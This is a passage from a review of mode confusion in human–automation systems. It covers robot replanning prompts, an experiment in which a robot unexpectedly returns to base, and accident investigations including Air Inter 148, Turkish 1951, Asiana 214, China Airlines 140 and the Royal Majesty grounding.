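To detect this, the software first rescales each of the path's three costs. If $J_i(\sigma)$ is the cost of path $\sigma$ for objective $i$, then

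$$o_i(\sigma)=\frac{J_i(\sigma)-\min J_i}{\max J_i-\min J_i},$$

where the minimum and maximum are over the candidate paths. The best candidate scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The user's colour mixture gives each objective a share, and the shares add up to one. Subtracting each share from 1.01 gives a vector $h'$ in which a strong preference corresponds to a low cost. The trigger fires when

$$\frac{h'\cdot o(\sigma)}{\lVert h'\rVert\,\lVert o(\sigma)\rVert}<c.$$

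The left side measures how closely the path's costs match the pattern the user asked for, and $c$ is its value for the original path.

Suppose the user asks only for stealth, so that $h'=(1.01,\,0.01,\,1.01)$. A path scores 0.99 if its rescaled costs are 0.8 for speed, 0.1 for stealth and 0.6 for fuel. If an enemy approaches and the stealth cost rises to 0.9, the score falls to 0.74, and the robot prompts the user to reconsider.

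Another trigger fires when the new route passes an obstacle on a different side, for example to the left of a building instead of the right. Such routes belong to different homotopy classes, meaning that one cannot be bent into the other without crossing an obstacle. The user may care about this difference even if both routes match her colour mixture. The fourth trigger fires when the user pauses the robot, which she can do at any time, and puts it on a new route.

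At each prompt, the map shows the current path as a dashed line and the proposed one as a solid line, and the user chooses to stay or switch. To avoid annoying the user, Shaikh and Goodrich planned to allow a timed prompt between any two prompts of the other kinds, but an important change might then have to wait for the timer. They don't specify what the robot should do if the user doesn't answer. At the time of the paper, they had run only simulations and were still planning a user study.

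The three designs divide authority differently:

| Design | Who may interrupt | At what level | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded control in 3T, Kortenkamp and colleagues | The user, at any time; the plan can also call for a human turn | Whole plan before the start; a single action or the joints during execution | The user selects "autonomous", and the software checks the world and continues |
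| Plan approval, Al-Hussaini and colleagues | The person, before execution | The plan, or direct control where the workspace model is uncertain | The person authorises a plan |
| Replanning triggers, Shaikh and Goodrich | The robot, by a prompt; the user, by pausing | The route | The user stays with the old route or switches to the new one |

Only the 3T design deals directly with a plan that a manual turn has made stale. The replanning triggers would help when a change in the world affects the route's costs, and approval would help only if the planner updated its model before showing the plan.

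### A robot that turned for home

These designs all assume that the operator will notice a change of plan when the interface shows one. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, using a real ground robot and 13 French defence staff experienced in operating robots. The participants sat indoors, out of sight of the robot, and had to use its camera to read two short messages on either side of a target.

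The robot drove itself to the search area, and the participant then took over with a joystick to inspect the target. During the inspection, an experimenter triggered a false low-battery warning. The robot switched from manual to supervised mode and started back to base. The battery icon turned orange with a message below it, the new mode flashed twice, and the mission display changed to "Back to Base".

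Nine of the 13 participants kept trying to inspect the target instead of letting the robot return. The robot's behaviour surprised all nine, who said afterwards that they had not noticed the battery warning or the other changes on the screen. Eye-tracking data supported part of this account, since none of the nine looked at the battery display during the failure. The other four all looked at it at least once and let the robot return.

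Ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation. The researchers had told participants what the robot would do if its battery ran low, trained them once on that event and checked that they had understood. The joystick may have helped to hide the change, because moving it in supervised mode still gave participants control until they released it. The robot therefore responded to the joystick in both modes, and the difference would have become obvious only when they let go and the robot drove off on its own.

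The physiological results are harder to interpret. During the failure, the nine's heart rates averaged about 17 beats a minute above resting, compared with 3 for the other four. Dehais and colleagues take this as a sign of stress from the conflict. But the nine were still working on a difficult task while the four had let the robot go, which could account for some of the difference. The group of four was also too small for a statistical comparison.

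In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tested a remedy in the same scenario. Eight of the 12 people in the control group persisted with the target. For another 11 people, the interface removed the camera picture for one second at the moment of the failure, then displayed an explanation of the robot's behaviour for three seconds. The picture then returned with the explanation on top of it for another three seconds. All 11 understood what the robot was doing, and 10 let it go home. The eleventh disagreed with the robot's plan and carried on because he thought there was enough power left.

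The remedy interrupted what people were looking at, explained the situation and stopped the robot for a few seconds. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most. Both studies drew on staff of the same institute, and some people may have taken part in both, so it would be unwise to pool their results.

The studies show that correctly displaying the mode and the new plan does not always prevent confusion, even among trained operators. They provide less evidence about how people understand a sophisticated planner, because the return to base was a fixed safety procedure that the researchers had explained beforehand. A planner that can choose among many responses would be harder to anticipate.

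Other work suggests that operators lose track of events when a robot makes more of the decisions. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) varied how much control a robot had over the schedule of a team of people and robots. People were less aware of what their team was doing when the robot had more control. Gombolay and colleagues also cite earlier findings that people usually prefer the robot to have greater autonomy, so people's preferences are a poor guide to how well they can follow what it is doing.

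*Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) reports a field study of people working with a remote exploration robot. It describes how hard it is to maintain a shared mental model with a highly autonomous system. This supports the same concern outside the laboratory, but the study does not measure the risk of a bad takeover.

### Fewer handovers or readier operators?

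A more capable planner should need help less often, and fewer handovers mean fewer chances for a stale plan or a false belief about who is in control. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals in 2023 and found support for greater autonomy among them. One feared operators "grabbing the stick" and burning all the propellant. Another worked for a company that let people abort an operation so that they would trust the system more, although an abort at the wrong time could make the situation more dangerous.

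But the professionals also wanted a person to take over when something unexpected went wrong. That person would have had little recent practice and might not have followed the plan. Gombolay and colleagues describe an experiment by Endsley and Kaber in which more automation improved performance as long as it worked, but operators did much worse when it failed.

These claims are compatible, and which effect matters more depends on how quickly readiness declines. If a better planner reduces handovers from 100 to 10 a year, the number that go wrong will fall unless each one becomes at least ten times as likely to go wrong. That could happen, because the planner will presumably handle the easy cases first and leave the hard ones to the operator. Neither experiment by Dehais and colleagues varied how often people took over, so they cannot show which effect matters more. Studies of drivers who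 take over from automated cars come closer to testing this.

The machine's ability to wait is also important. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes planners that do not account for human help from those that include it in their plans. He calls a system with the second kind of planner "strong" if it always stays in a safe state, even when people respond slowly or make mistakes. The Mars rover Curiosity's planner does not model human help, but the rover can still wait for it. When Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode until engineers on Earth have worked out what to do. An unprepared operator then delays the mission but need not endanger the rover.

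A car in dense traffic can't wait so easily. Zilberstein argues that its planner must allow for the time a driver needs to look around and understand the situation. That time depends on what the driver was doing before and how tired he is. Zilberstein also suggests that a strong system could override human actions that would make the goal unreachable. This might prevent some bad takeovers, but it would also limit the operator's authority, and such limits are one of the features that Leveson and colleagues linked to mode confusion. The interface would have to show when the software was overriding a command and why.

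A designer who wants fewer emergency handovers could still schedule routine ones. Kortenkamp and colleagues give practice as one reason for a user to take control of the arm, even when the robot needs no help. Routine handovers keep the operator familiar with the machine, and the planner has to check the state of the world again after each one.

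## Aircraft accidents

Dehais and colleagues could ask their participants what they had noticed. After an airline accident, the pilots are often dead, and investigators have to work out what the pilots believed from two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and the cockpit voice recorder stores speech and warning sounds. The recordings usually show quite precisely what the aircraft did, but they show what a pilot believed only if the pilot mentioned it. The strength of the evidence for mode confusion therefore depends on how well investigators can establish what the pilot believed.

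### 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The aircraft had begun its final descent at the right place, but it descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800.

The A320's autopilot offered two ways to control a descent like the one into Strasbourg. In flight path angle mode, the pilot set the angle of descent. In vertical speed mode, he set the rate in feet per minute. A button in the middle of the control panel switched between them, but both modes used the same knob and window, some distance to the right. The approach called for an angle of 3.3 degrees, which the window would have displayed as "3.3". In vertical speed mode, the window left off the last two digits of the rate, so 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "33". The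 letters identifying the mode were about a third the size of these digits.

The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) concludes that the aircraft was almost certainly in vertical speed mode from the final turn until the impact. The French investigators had no direct evidence of which mode the crew thought was active, so they proceeded by elimination. They divided the possible causes of the steep descent by whether the aircraft had responded normally to the crew's commands, then kept subdividing each group until they could test each possibility against the recordings and the wreckage.

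This allowed them to exclude engine failure, damage in flight and errors in the radio beacons as causes of the steep descent. They also thought it highly improbable that the captain had meant to descend so fast. He had told his co-pilot that they would descend at 3.3 degrees, and both men knew there was high ground below their path. Three explanations remained:

- The crew believed that flight path angle mode was active and set 3.3 degrees. They had either forgotten to press the mode button or pressed an identical button near the knob, which switched the altitude display to metres. The Commission considered this quite probable.
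- The captain knew that the aircraft was in vertical speed mode, but under pressure he dialled the number he remembered from his briefing. The Commission considered this quite probable too.
- The panel was faulty. Either the mode button did not work, or the panel passed on a different value from the one the captain had set. The Commission considered this not very probable.

Only some of the possible explanations for the Strasbourg accident involve mode confusion. If the captain dialled a remembered number from habit, he knew which mode was active but mistook what the number meant in that mode. If the button was broken, the crew would have been confused about the mode without making a mistake, since they would have had good reason to think it had changed. The Commission did not choose between forgetting the mode and dialling from habit, so citing Strasbourg as a proven case of mode confusion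 goes beyond the investigators' findings.

The best evidence that the briefed angle had something to do with the descent is that the selected vertical speed had the same two digits. The Commission also considered whether the captain had spun the knob quickly to start the descent, meaning to correct the value later. This was physically possible, since one full turn in vertical speed mode adds 3,200 feet per minute. But the Commission thought it less likely, because the knob would have had to stop at exactly those two digits by chance.

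It is harder to explain why neither pilot noticed during the 58-second descent. The display in front of each pilot put a white box around a newly active mode for ten seconds, but a pilot had to look almost straight at the box to read the letters in it. The display did not show the vertical speed or angle the crew had selected, so they could not check the number there. The pointer for actual vertical speed reached the end of its scale at 2,000 feet per minute. Beyond that, the indicator turned amber and showed the rate as a two-digit number. It was probably amber for the last 40 seconds.

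A controller had guided the aircraft by radar to a position from which it could not line up with the approach in time, and the pilots talked almost entirely about getting back on track. About 28 seconds before the impact, the captain extended the airbrakes because the speed was rising, apparently without asking why. Twelve seconds later he said, "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend", but the co-pilot was already talking about the track. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. The Commission's chapter *Facts Established by the Investigation* records that the aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted them to the mountain.

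In its chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident*, the Commission attributed the crew's failure to notice the error to factors including poor communication, missing cross-checks, the late change of plan and the sudden workload. It also criticised the displays, which it found suitable for normal situations but not sufficient to warn a crew that had made an error. The Commission believed the panel's layout made such mistakes more likely, but it could not demonstrate that the layout had caused the one on this flight.

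### Landing mode at 2,000 feet

The automation on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 entered the critical mode by itself, whereas the Strasbourg crew had given the autopilot a command but misunderstood it. The aircraft, a Boeing 737-800, crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

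The autopilot steered the aircraft while a separate autothrottle set the engine thrust. The two systems used different radio altimeters, instruments that use radio waves to measure height above the ground. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet during the approach. The altimeter system did not detect the error, so the autothrottle continued to use this reading. The active autopilot received the correct height from the right altimeter.

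The accident then developed in several steps:

1. Air traffic control turned the aircraft towards the runway late and kept it at 2,000 feet, which left it above the glide path, the sloping path to the runway. The crew selected vertical speed mode to descend to it.
2. With the flaps out, altitude hold off and a height reading below zero, the conditions for "retard flare" were now true. In this mode, which normally activates below 27 feet, the autothrottle cuts the thrust for touchdown.
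3. The engines went to idle. The crew wanted to descend and slow down at the same time, so this was what they expected to happen.
4. At 750 feet, the speed fell below the selected 144 knots. The autothrottle should have added thrust but kept the engines at idle, and the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glide path, which slowed the aircraft further.
5. At 460 feet the stick shaker, which warns of an approaching stall, went off. The first officer pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took over, which probably interrupted him, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle.

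According to a timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), the warning began 24 seconds after the speed dropped below 144 knots. The captain applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning began, but by then the aircraft had stalled and, at about 350 feet, was too low to recover.

The pilots' displays showed "RETARD" throughout, which could mean either retard flare or "retard descent", a mode in which the engines idle during an ordinary descent. After retard descent, the autothrottle normally goes into a standby mode that protects the aircraft from flying too slowly, but it gives no such protection in retard flare. The interface was therefore ambiguous in the sense of Leveson's list.

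The display was not completely ambiguous, however. The Safety Board commissioned a separate study of the crew's behaviour from the human factors researcher Sidney Dekker. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) notes that the display would normally have changed to "MCP SPD" when the crew selected vertical speed mode. A pilot who remembered this could have seen that something was wrong. Dekker thinks it unlikely that the first officer, a trainee on his 17th flight in a 737, would have readily recalled it. That leaves open whether the captain, an instructor with almost 11,000 hours on the type, looked at the display and, if he did, why he also missed the problem.

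Dekker argues that the crew believed the autothrottle was following their instructions, and that for about 70 seconds everything the aircraft did was consistent with this belief. To discover the error, they then had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down and that the mode display had not changed, while they were also reading through the landing checklist. Dekker classifies the accident as an automation surprise and traces it to a "buggy" mental model. Nothing in the pilots' manuals or training explained that the autothrottle always took its height from the left altimeter, whichever autopilot was flying.

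Dekker's account is weaker where he suggests that the crew may have used the right autopilot to protect the automation from the faulty left radio altimeter. The captain said "Radio Altimeter" while a landing gear warning was sounding at about 8,000 feet, so the crew probably knew that something was wrong with the left instrument. But in Dekker's own timeline, someone tried to engage the left autopilot as well about three minutes before the crash, which a crew deliberately avoiding the left altimeter would hardly have done. According to AeroSafety World, Turkish Airlines trained its pilots to fly such approaches with both autopilots on. The right autopilot may have been on simply because the first officer sat on the right. This does not affect Dekker's main argument, which requires only that the crew expected the autothrottle to hold the selected speed.

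The Safety Board agreed that the pilots could not have known which systems were using the wrong height. But it also attributed the accident to their failure to monitor the speed and the angle of the nose, and to their incorrect response to the stall warning. The frame of the speed indicator had flashed, and the artificial horizon had shown the nose far too high. Dekker doesn't dispute that this information was there, but he objects to the remedy it seems to suggest, which is to tell pilots to distrust the automation and watch it more closely. He thinks this advice ignores decades of research on how people monitor machines and leaves in place a design that lets one faulty sensor cause an accident.

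Both accounts fit the recordings. The Board identified the checks that would have saved the aircraft, and Dekker tried to explain why a competent crew might not make them. His explanation is plausible, but the case can't show how often other crews would have missed the same signs.

### An autothrottle on hold

In a similar accident four years later, on 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died, but everyone in the cockpit survived, so investigators could interview the pilots.

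The weather was clear, and the crew were flying a visual approach because the radio signal for the glide path was out of service. The aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to an altitude set on the control panel. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into "hold", in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control the speed.

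The displays showed "HOLD", but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that none of the three pilots in the cockpit had noticed the autothrottle's change to hold mode. The pilot flying expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The 777 had a function that normally did this, but it did not work in hold mode. The speed fell from the target of 137 knots to about 103. The crew recognised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but did not begin to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

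The NTSB listed four probable causes: the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's poor management of the descent, their inadequate monitoring of the speed and their late decision to abandon the landing. It also cited contributing factors that had made a mode error more likely, namely the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. The official finding of a mode problem is much clearer here than in the Strasbourg accident.

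The data recorder could show that the speed had fallen and that nobody had added thrust, but the data would have looked much the same if the crew had simply forgotten about the speed. In interviews, the pilot said he had believed the autothrottle would keep the speed from falling too low. His account is imperfect evidence, because a pilot who has just crashed may misremember his reasoning or have an interest in blaming the automation. But the investigators did not have to rely on his word alone, because the 777's autothrottle did provide this protection in most modes, which made his belief reasonable.

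In both accidents, the crew initially wanted idle thrust, which became dangerous only when the speed dropped below the target. A faulty sensor triggered a mode change on the Turkish flight while the crew were doing something else, whereas the Asiana pilot triggered one by moving the levers, intending to command thrust. Having the autothrottle compare both altimeters could prevent a repeat of the Turkish accident, but it would not have helped the Asiana crew.

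### Pushing against the autopilot

A pilot who disagrees with what an autopilot is doing will often push on the controls. The result depends on the designer's rule for conflicting commands, and accidents have occurred under opposite rules.

China Airlines flight 140 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994 with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally activated the go-around switches on the throttles, according to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) summary of the accident. A go-around is an abandoned landing, so the autothrottle increased the thrust and the aircraft rose above the glide path. He pushed the control column forward to return to it. The crew then engaged the autopilot while go-around mode was still active.

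The first officer and the autopilot were now controlling different parts of the tail. His pushing moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, to lower the nose. The autopilot compensated by tilting the whole horizontal tail surface, the stabilizer, to raise the nose. For a while the two effects roughly cancelled, so the aircraft continued its approach while the stabilizer moved towards its nose-up limit. When the captain took over and decided to go around after all, high thrust and the tilted stabilizer pitched the aircraft steeply upwards. It stalled and crashed. The Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, lists 264 deaths among the 271 people on board.

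The crew at Nagoya seem to have known that the aircraft had entered go-around mode, although the accident is often cited as a case of mode confusion. On the voice recording, the captain tells the first officer that the first officer has triggered the go lever and orders him to disengage it. The first officer was unable to do this and did not immediately tell the captain, who did not check. The crew may have believed for a time that they had left go-around mode, but the more serious problem was that they did not fully understand what the autopilot would do if a pilot pushed against it.

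The official report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), supports this reading. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the sequence began with the accidental activation of the go lever. It also found that neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or what happened when a pilot overrode the autopilot, and that unclear manuals had contributed to this. This gap in understanding counts as mode confusion under the broad definition that Joshi and colleagues use, but the evidence is weaker under the narrow one. According to FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport*, the investigators' final report criticised the design of the flight control computers as well as pilot error and the airline's training.

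The same hazard had appeared on 11 February 1991, when the crew of an Airbus A310 flown by the German airline Interflug pushed against the autopilot's climb during a go-around at Moscow. As in the China Airlines crash, the autopilot moved the stabilizer nose-up. After it disconnected, the aircraft pitched up until it was almost vertical and stalled several times before the crew regained control and landed with no deaths. It was one of three similar incidents with Airbus aircraft by 1991. In 1993 Airbus recommended a modification that would disengage the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the column in go-around mode. China Airlines had scheduled the modification for the aircraft that crashed but had not yet carried it out.

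The Interflug incident makes the explanation of Nagoya more convincing, because a different crew on a related aircraft had reacted to the same mode in the same way, and the autopilot had responded as it did at Nagoya. The Interflug crew landed safely largely because they had more height in which to recover.

The modification would have made the autopilot give way to the pilot, but an earlier accident shows how this can go wrong. On 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed TriStar, was circling near Miami with the autopilot holding it at 2,000 feet while the crew investigated a landing gear light that had not come on. On this aircraft, moderate pressure on the control column released altitude hold but left the autopilot on, so the aircraft kept the pitch attitude the pilot's push had given it.

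The NTSB thought the captain had probably nudged the column when he turned to speak to the flight engineer. The aircraft began a gentle descent over the dark Everglades. The crew believed it was still holding its altitude, and seconds before impact the first officer asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The crash killed 101 people. The mode indicators may have misled the crew, because the two autopilot computers required different forces to release altitude hold. A push of 15 to 20 pounds could release it on the captain's side while the first officer's panel still showed it as active. A chime sounded when the aircraft had lost 250 feet, but nobody responded. The NTSB gave the crew's failure to monitor their instruments as the probable cause.

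| | Eastern 401 | China Airlines 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's action on the column | Probably an accidental nudge | A deliberate, sustained push |
| Effect on the automation | Altitude hold released, autopilot still on | Autopilot stayed in go-around mode and trimmed against the pilot |
| What the crew probably believed | The autopilot was holding 2,000 feet | The push would bring the aircraft back to the glide path |
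| Warning | A chime that nobody answered; possibly a wrong mode light | No direct warning that the stabilizer was out of position |
| Deaths | 101 | 264 |

Each aircraft's rule for handling a push on the control column would have helped the other crew. If a push had released the autopilot at Nagoya, the stabilizer would have stopped moving against the first officer. If the TriStar had ignored a light push, it would have stayed at 2,000 feet. A minimum force for overriding the autopilot can't by itself separate deliberate pushes from accidental ones, because some accidental knocks are hard and some deliberate corrections are gentle. The crew also need an unmistakable signal that their push has changed the mode, and another if the automation is still working against them. Later rules on disengaging autopilots are meant to provide both signals.

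The robot that Dehais and colleagues used had a similar weakness, because its joystick let an operator briefly override the return to base without taking control.

### The right mode and the wrong beacon

Some accidents involving automation look like cases of mode confusion but are not, such as the crash of American Airlines flight 965. The Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, on 20 December 1995, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

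The controller had offered the crew a more direct approach, and they hurried to reprogram the flight management computer. They wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo, which their chart labelled "R". When they entered this letter, the computer displayed a list of beacons with Romeo, near Bogotá, at the top. Rozo was not on the list because it was stored under its full name. They selected the first entry, and the aircraft turned left towards Romeo, away from the valley that led to the airport. By the time they noticed and turned back, they had descended among the mountains.

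The aircraft was in the mode the crew had intended, in which it followed the programmed route. Their mistake was about the route, so a mode display could not have revealed it. The map display showed the turn, but the crew had to compare the new route with the one they had in mind to recognise the error. The Colombian investigators cited the crew's failure to plan the approach adequately, their loss of awareness of position and terrain, and their failure to go back to basic radio navigation when the computer's guidance became confusing.

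This is the same kind of problem as a planner with a faulty plan, except that the crew had entered the fault themselves. They had in effect approved a plan without examining it. A display that prompted them to confirm a beacon more than 100 miles away, or showed the new route before the aircraft began to follow it, might have given them a better chance of noticing the error.

### How far accident reports can go

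The four main investigations reached quite different conclusions about the crews' beliefs:

| Accident | What the crew probably believed | Actual mode | Official conclusion about the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Inter 148 | Flight path angle mode was active, or the number was right for vertical speed mode | Vertical speed | Left open; both explanations "quite probable" |
| China Airlines 140 | A push on the column would restore the descent | Go-around, with the autopilot on | Crew did not sufficiently understand the mode change and the override |
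| Turkish 1951 | The autothrottle would hold the selected speed | Retard flare | Crew could not have known the autothrottle used the wrong height; Dekker concluded that it was an automation surprise |
| Asiana 214 | The autothrottle would prevent a low speed | Hold | Crew did not notice the mode; design and training made mode error more likely |

The differences have a lot to do with the evidence available. The Asiana pilots could explain what they had expected, but the Strasbourg pilots died, and nothing they said on the recording identifies the mode they thought was active. Their silence about the mode is compatible with mode confusion, a number dialled from habit or even a faulty button, since in each case the crew would have thought everything was normal.

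Translation adds some uncertainty. The Nagoya crew spoke mostly Chinese, and the Japanese investigators warn in the English version of their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) that only the Japanese text is authentic. An English reader trying to judge whether the captain thought he was still in go-around mode may therefore be relying on a translation of a translation. Dekker printed the Turkish crew's original words beside his English version so that others can check the translation.

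Even a perfect transcript would not fully explain why a crew acted as it did. Dekker writes that the data always "underdetermine" the explanation, meaning that more than one explanation fits them. He aims for the most plausible account and accepts that others may reach a different one. This approach can allow circular reasoning, because the falling speed alone is not independent evidence that the crew trusted the autothrottle. The manuals and training records that Dekker examined are better evidence, because they existed before the flight and would have misled other crews in the same way.

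Hindsight also distorts accident analysis, because an investigator who knows the outcome tends to reduce a busy minute to whether the crew noticed one piece of data. Dekker distinguishes between data that were physically available in a cockpit and data that the crew could realistically have observed, given the display's design and their other tasks. After the Strasbourg accident, it is easy to see that the amber vertical speed was the most important number in the cockpit, but for the crew it was one of many items on a display where several others were also in colour.

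An account that makes every action look reasonable from the crew's point of view can excuse errors that most crews would not have made. The Strasbourg pilots omitted the routine checks of height against distance that their airline required for the approach, and the Turkish crew continued below 1,000 feet although they had not finished their landing preparations. A confusing display does not obviously explain these lapses. A single accident cannot show how much the display contributed, because that would require observing other crews with the same display.

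An accident report cannot establish how much each cause contributed to a crash. The Strasbourg aircraft might not have crashed if the descent had been correct, if the controller had positioned it better, if either pilot had checked the altitude, or if it had carried a ground proximity warning system. Mode confusion was one possible cause among several, so counting the accidents in which it played a part would not show how many a better mode display would prevent.

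The purpose of an investigation also affects which causes it lists. The French Commission of Investigation stated that it had kept some hypotheses, including the corrupted value on the control panel, because they raised important safety questions, even if they probably had little to do with this accident. Investigators are right to do this, since their task is to prevent the next accident. But someone who collects causes from many reports and weights them equally will overstate the evidence for some of them.

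The biggest gap in such reports is the flights they never cover. Seven weeks before the Strasbourg accident, the same captain was levelling off in another A320 when its rate of descent unexpectedly rose to 5,000 feet per minute. He overrode the autopilot and levelled the aircraft himself. The airline and the manufacturer suggested wind or his use of the airbrakes as the cause but found no definite explanation. The Commission knew about the incident only because he had reported it. Many pilots who briefly misread a mode presumably correct the mistake within seconds and tell nobody.

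The Commission estimated that A320 crews made mode errors of the Strasbourg kind, and did not notice for some time, roughly once in 100,000 flying hours. It warned that such figures are always too low because they depend on voluntary reports. Without a reliable count, nobody can say how often mode confusion leads to an accident. Even when a single flight is investigated, it can be unclear what the crew noticed. SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009* notes that the Turkish aircraft's faulty altimeter had given wrong readings since shortly after take-off from Istanbul, and that investigators could not determine whether any of the pilots knew. The fault did no harm for most of the flight because the other conditions for retard flare were not yet met.

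## Accidents with ships, drones and cars

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, and the ship's officers testified at a hearing within a week. Investigators therefore had direct testimony about what the crew had believed, which the Strasbourg inquiry lacked. The officers had thought the ship was about 17 nautical miles further east, in the shipping lanes to Boston.

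### A position that was only an estimate

The ship had left Bermuda the day before with its autopilot in navigation mode. In this mode the autopilot follows a programmed track and corrects for wind and current, using the ship's position from a GPS satellite receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the receiver's antenna first lost contact about 52 minutes after departure, and the signal disappeared for good some 20 minutes later. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not include the effect of wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The drift averaged about half a knot and continued for 33 hours.

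The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in total and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had connected nothing to it. The map on the main console continued to show the ship on its track. The watch officers all knew what the letters meant but testified that they had not seen them on this voyage, although the crew plotted the ship's position every hour from the same receiver.

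The autopilot did not detect the change either. The receiver marked its data as invalid but still identified itself as a GPS source. The autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had expected a GPS receiver without a signal to send empty fields or a frozen position, so the autopilot did not check whether the data was marked invalid. The industry standard for such messages did not give the two manufacturers an agreed way to indicate dead reckoning, but the NTSB thought STN Atlas should have used the invalid marks anyway.

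A second safeguard failed for a different reason. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoned position and sounded an alarm if this differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, it used the same compass and speed log as the autopilot. The alarm was then comparing two nearly identical estimates and could have stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

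The officers were right that the autopilot was in navigation mode throughout, but they were wrong about the mode of the receiver that supplied its data. The case supports the point by Degani and colleagues that each component of a complex system has its own modes. The autopilot's process model contained the same error as the officers' mental model, so the console display matched what they already thought.

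The NTSB put the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, followed by poor training, deficient design and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The crew's earlier behaviour suggests that the false belief about the mode mattered as well as inattention. The GPS signal had often been unreliable before, and when it was, the map jumped about and the alarm usually sounded. The officers then took the autopilot out of navigation mode until the signal recovered, so they did respond to bad GPS data when they knew about it. This time the map moved smoothly and the alarm did not sound.

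Mode confusion explains the last few hours less well. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes and accepted it without visual confirmation. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The officer who relieved him never found the next buoy but told the captain he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on track. He did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero metres.

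The ship also carried a second position receiver, which used land-based radio signals and showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, the difference would have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the receivers. The damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

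### Who has the wheel?

The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017 while its crew was confused about which of several stations had control of the steering. No planner or autopilot was in command. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* puts the damage to the destroyer at over $100 million, while the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* estimates over $223 million.

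The helmsman normally steered with a wheel on the bridge. A second sailor, the lee helmsman, could sit beside him and control the propellers from a similar console, and an emergency station called aft steering was at the back of the ship. At 04:36 the captain ordered a change from automatic steering to "backup manual" mode. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau reports in *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) that in this mode any station could take control without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it. Soule writes on his blog that the captain believed this mode gave more direct communication with the steering, and that captains of other ships had told him they preferred it too.

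At about 05:19 the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the throttles at the same time, and ordered the lee helmsman to take over the throttles. While carrying out this order, someone also transferred the steering. The table combines the Singaporean timeline with the account in the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

| Time | Station with the steering | Events |
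|---|---|---|
| 05:20 | Helm, then lee helm | The transfer begins; the rudder moves to the centre and the ship starts to turn left |
| 05:21 | Lee helm | The helmsman reports a loss of steering; the bridge calls on aft steering to take over |
| 05:22 | Lee helm | The captain orders 10 knots, then 5; the lee helmsman slows only the left propeller |
| About 05:23:00 | Aft steering | The ship is turning left at half a degree per second |
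| 05:23:15 | Helm | The helmsman takes the steering back |
| Shortly afterwards | Aft steering | The rudder goes 33 degrees left; the crew then switch to a computer-assisted mode |
| 05:23:58 | Aft steering | The rudder is now to the right and the turn has almost stopped when the tanker hits the ship |

This sequence contains four transfers. The Diplomat (2017) counted five in the two minutes after the helmsman's report.

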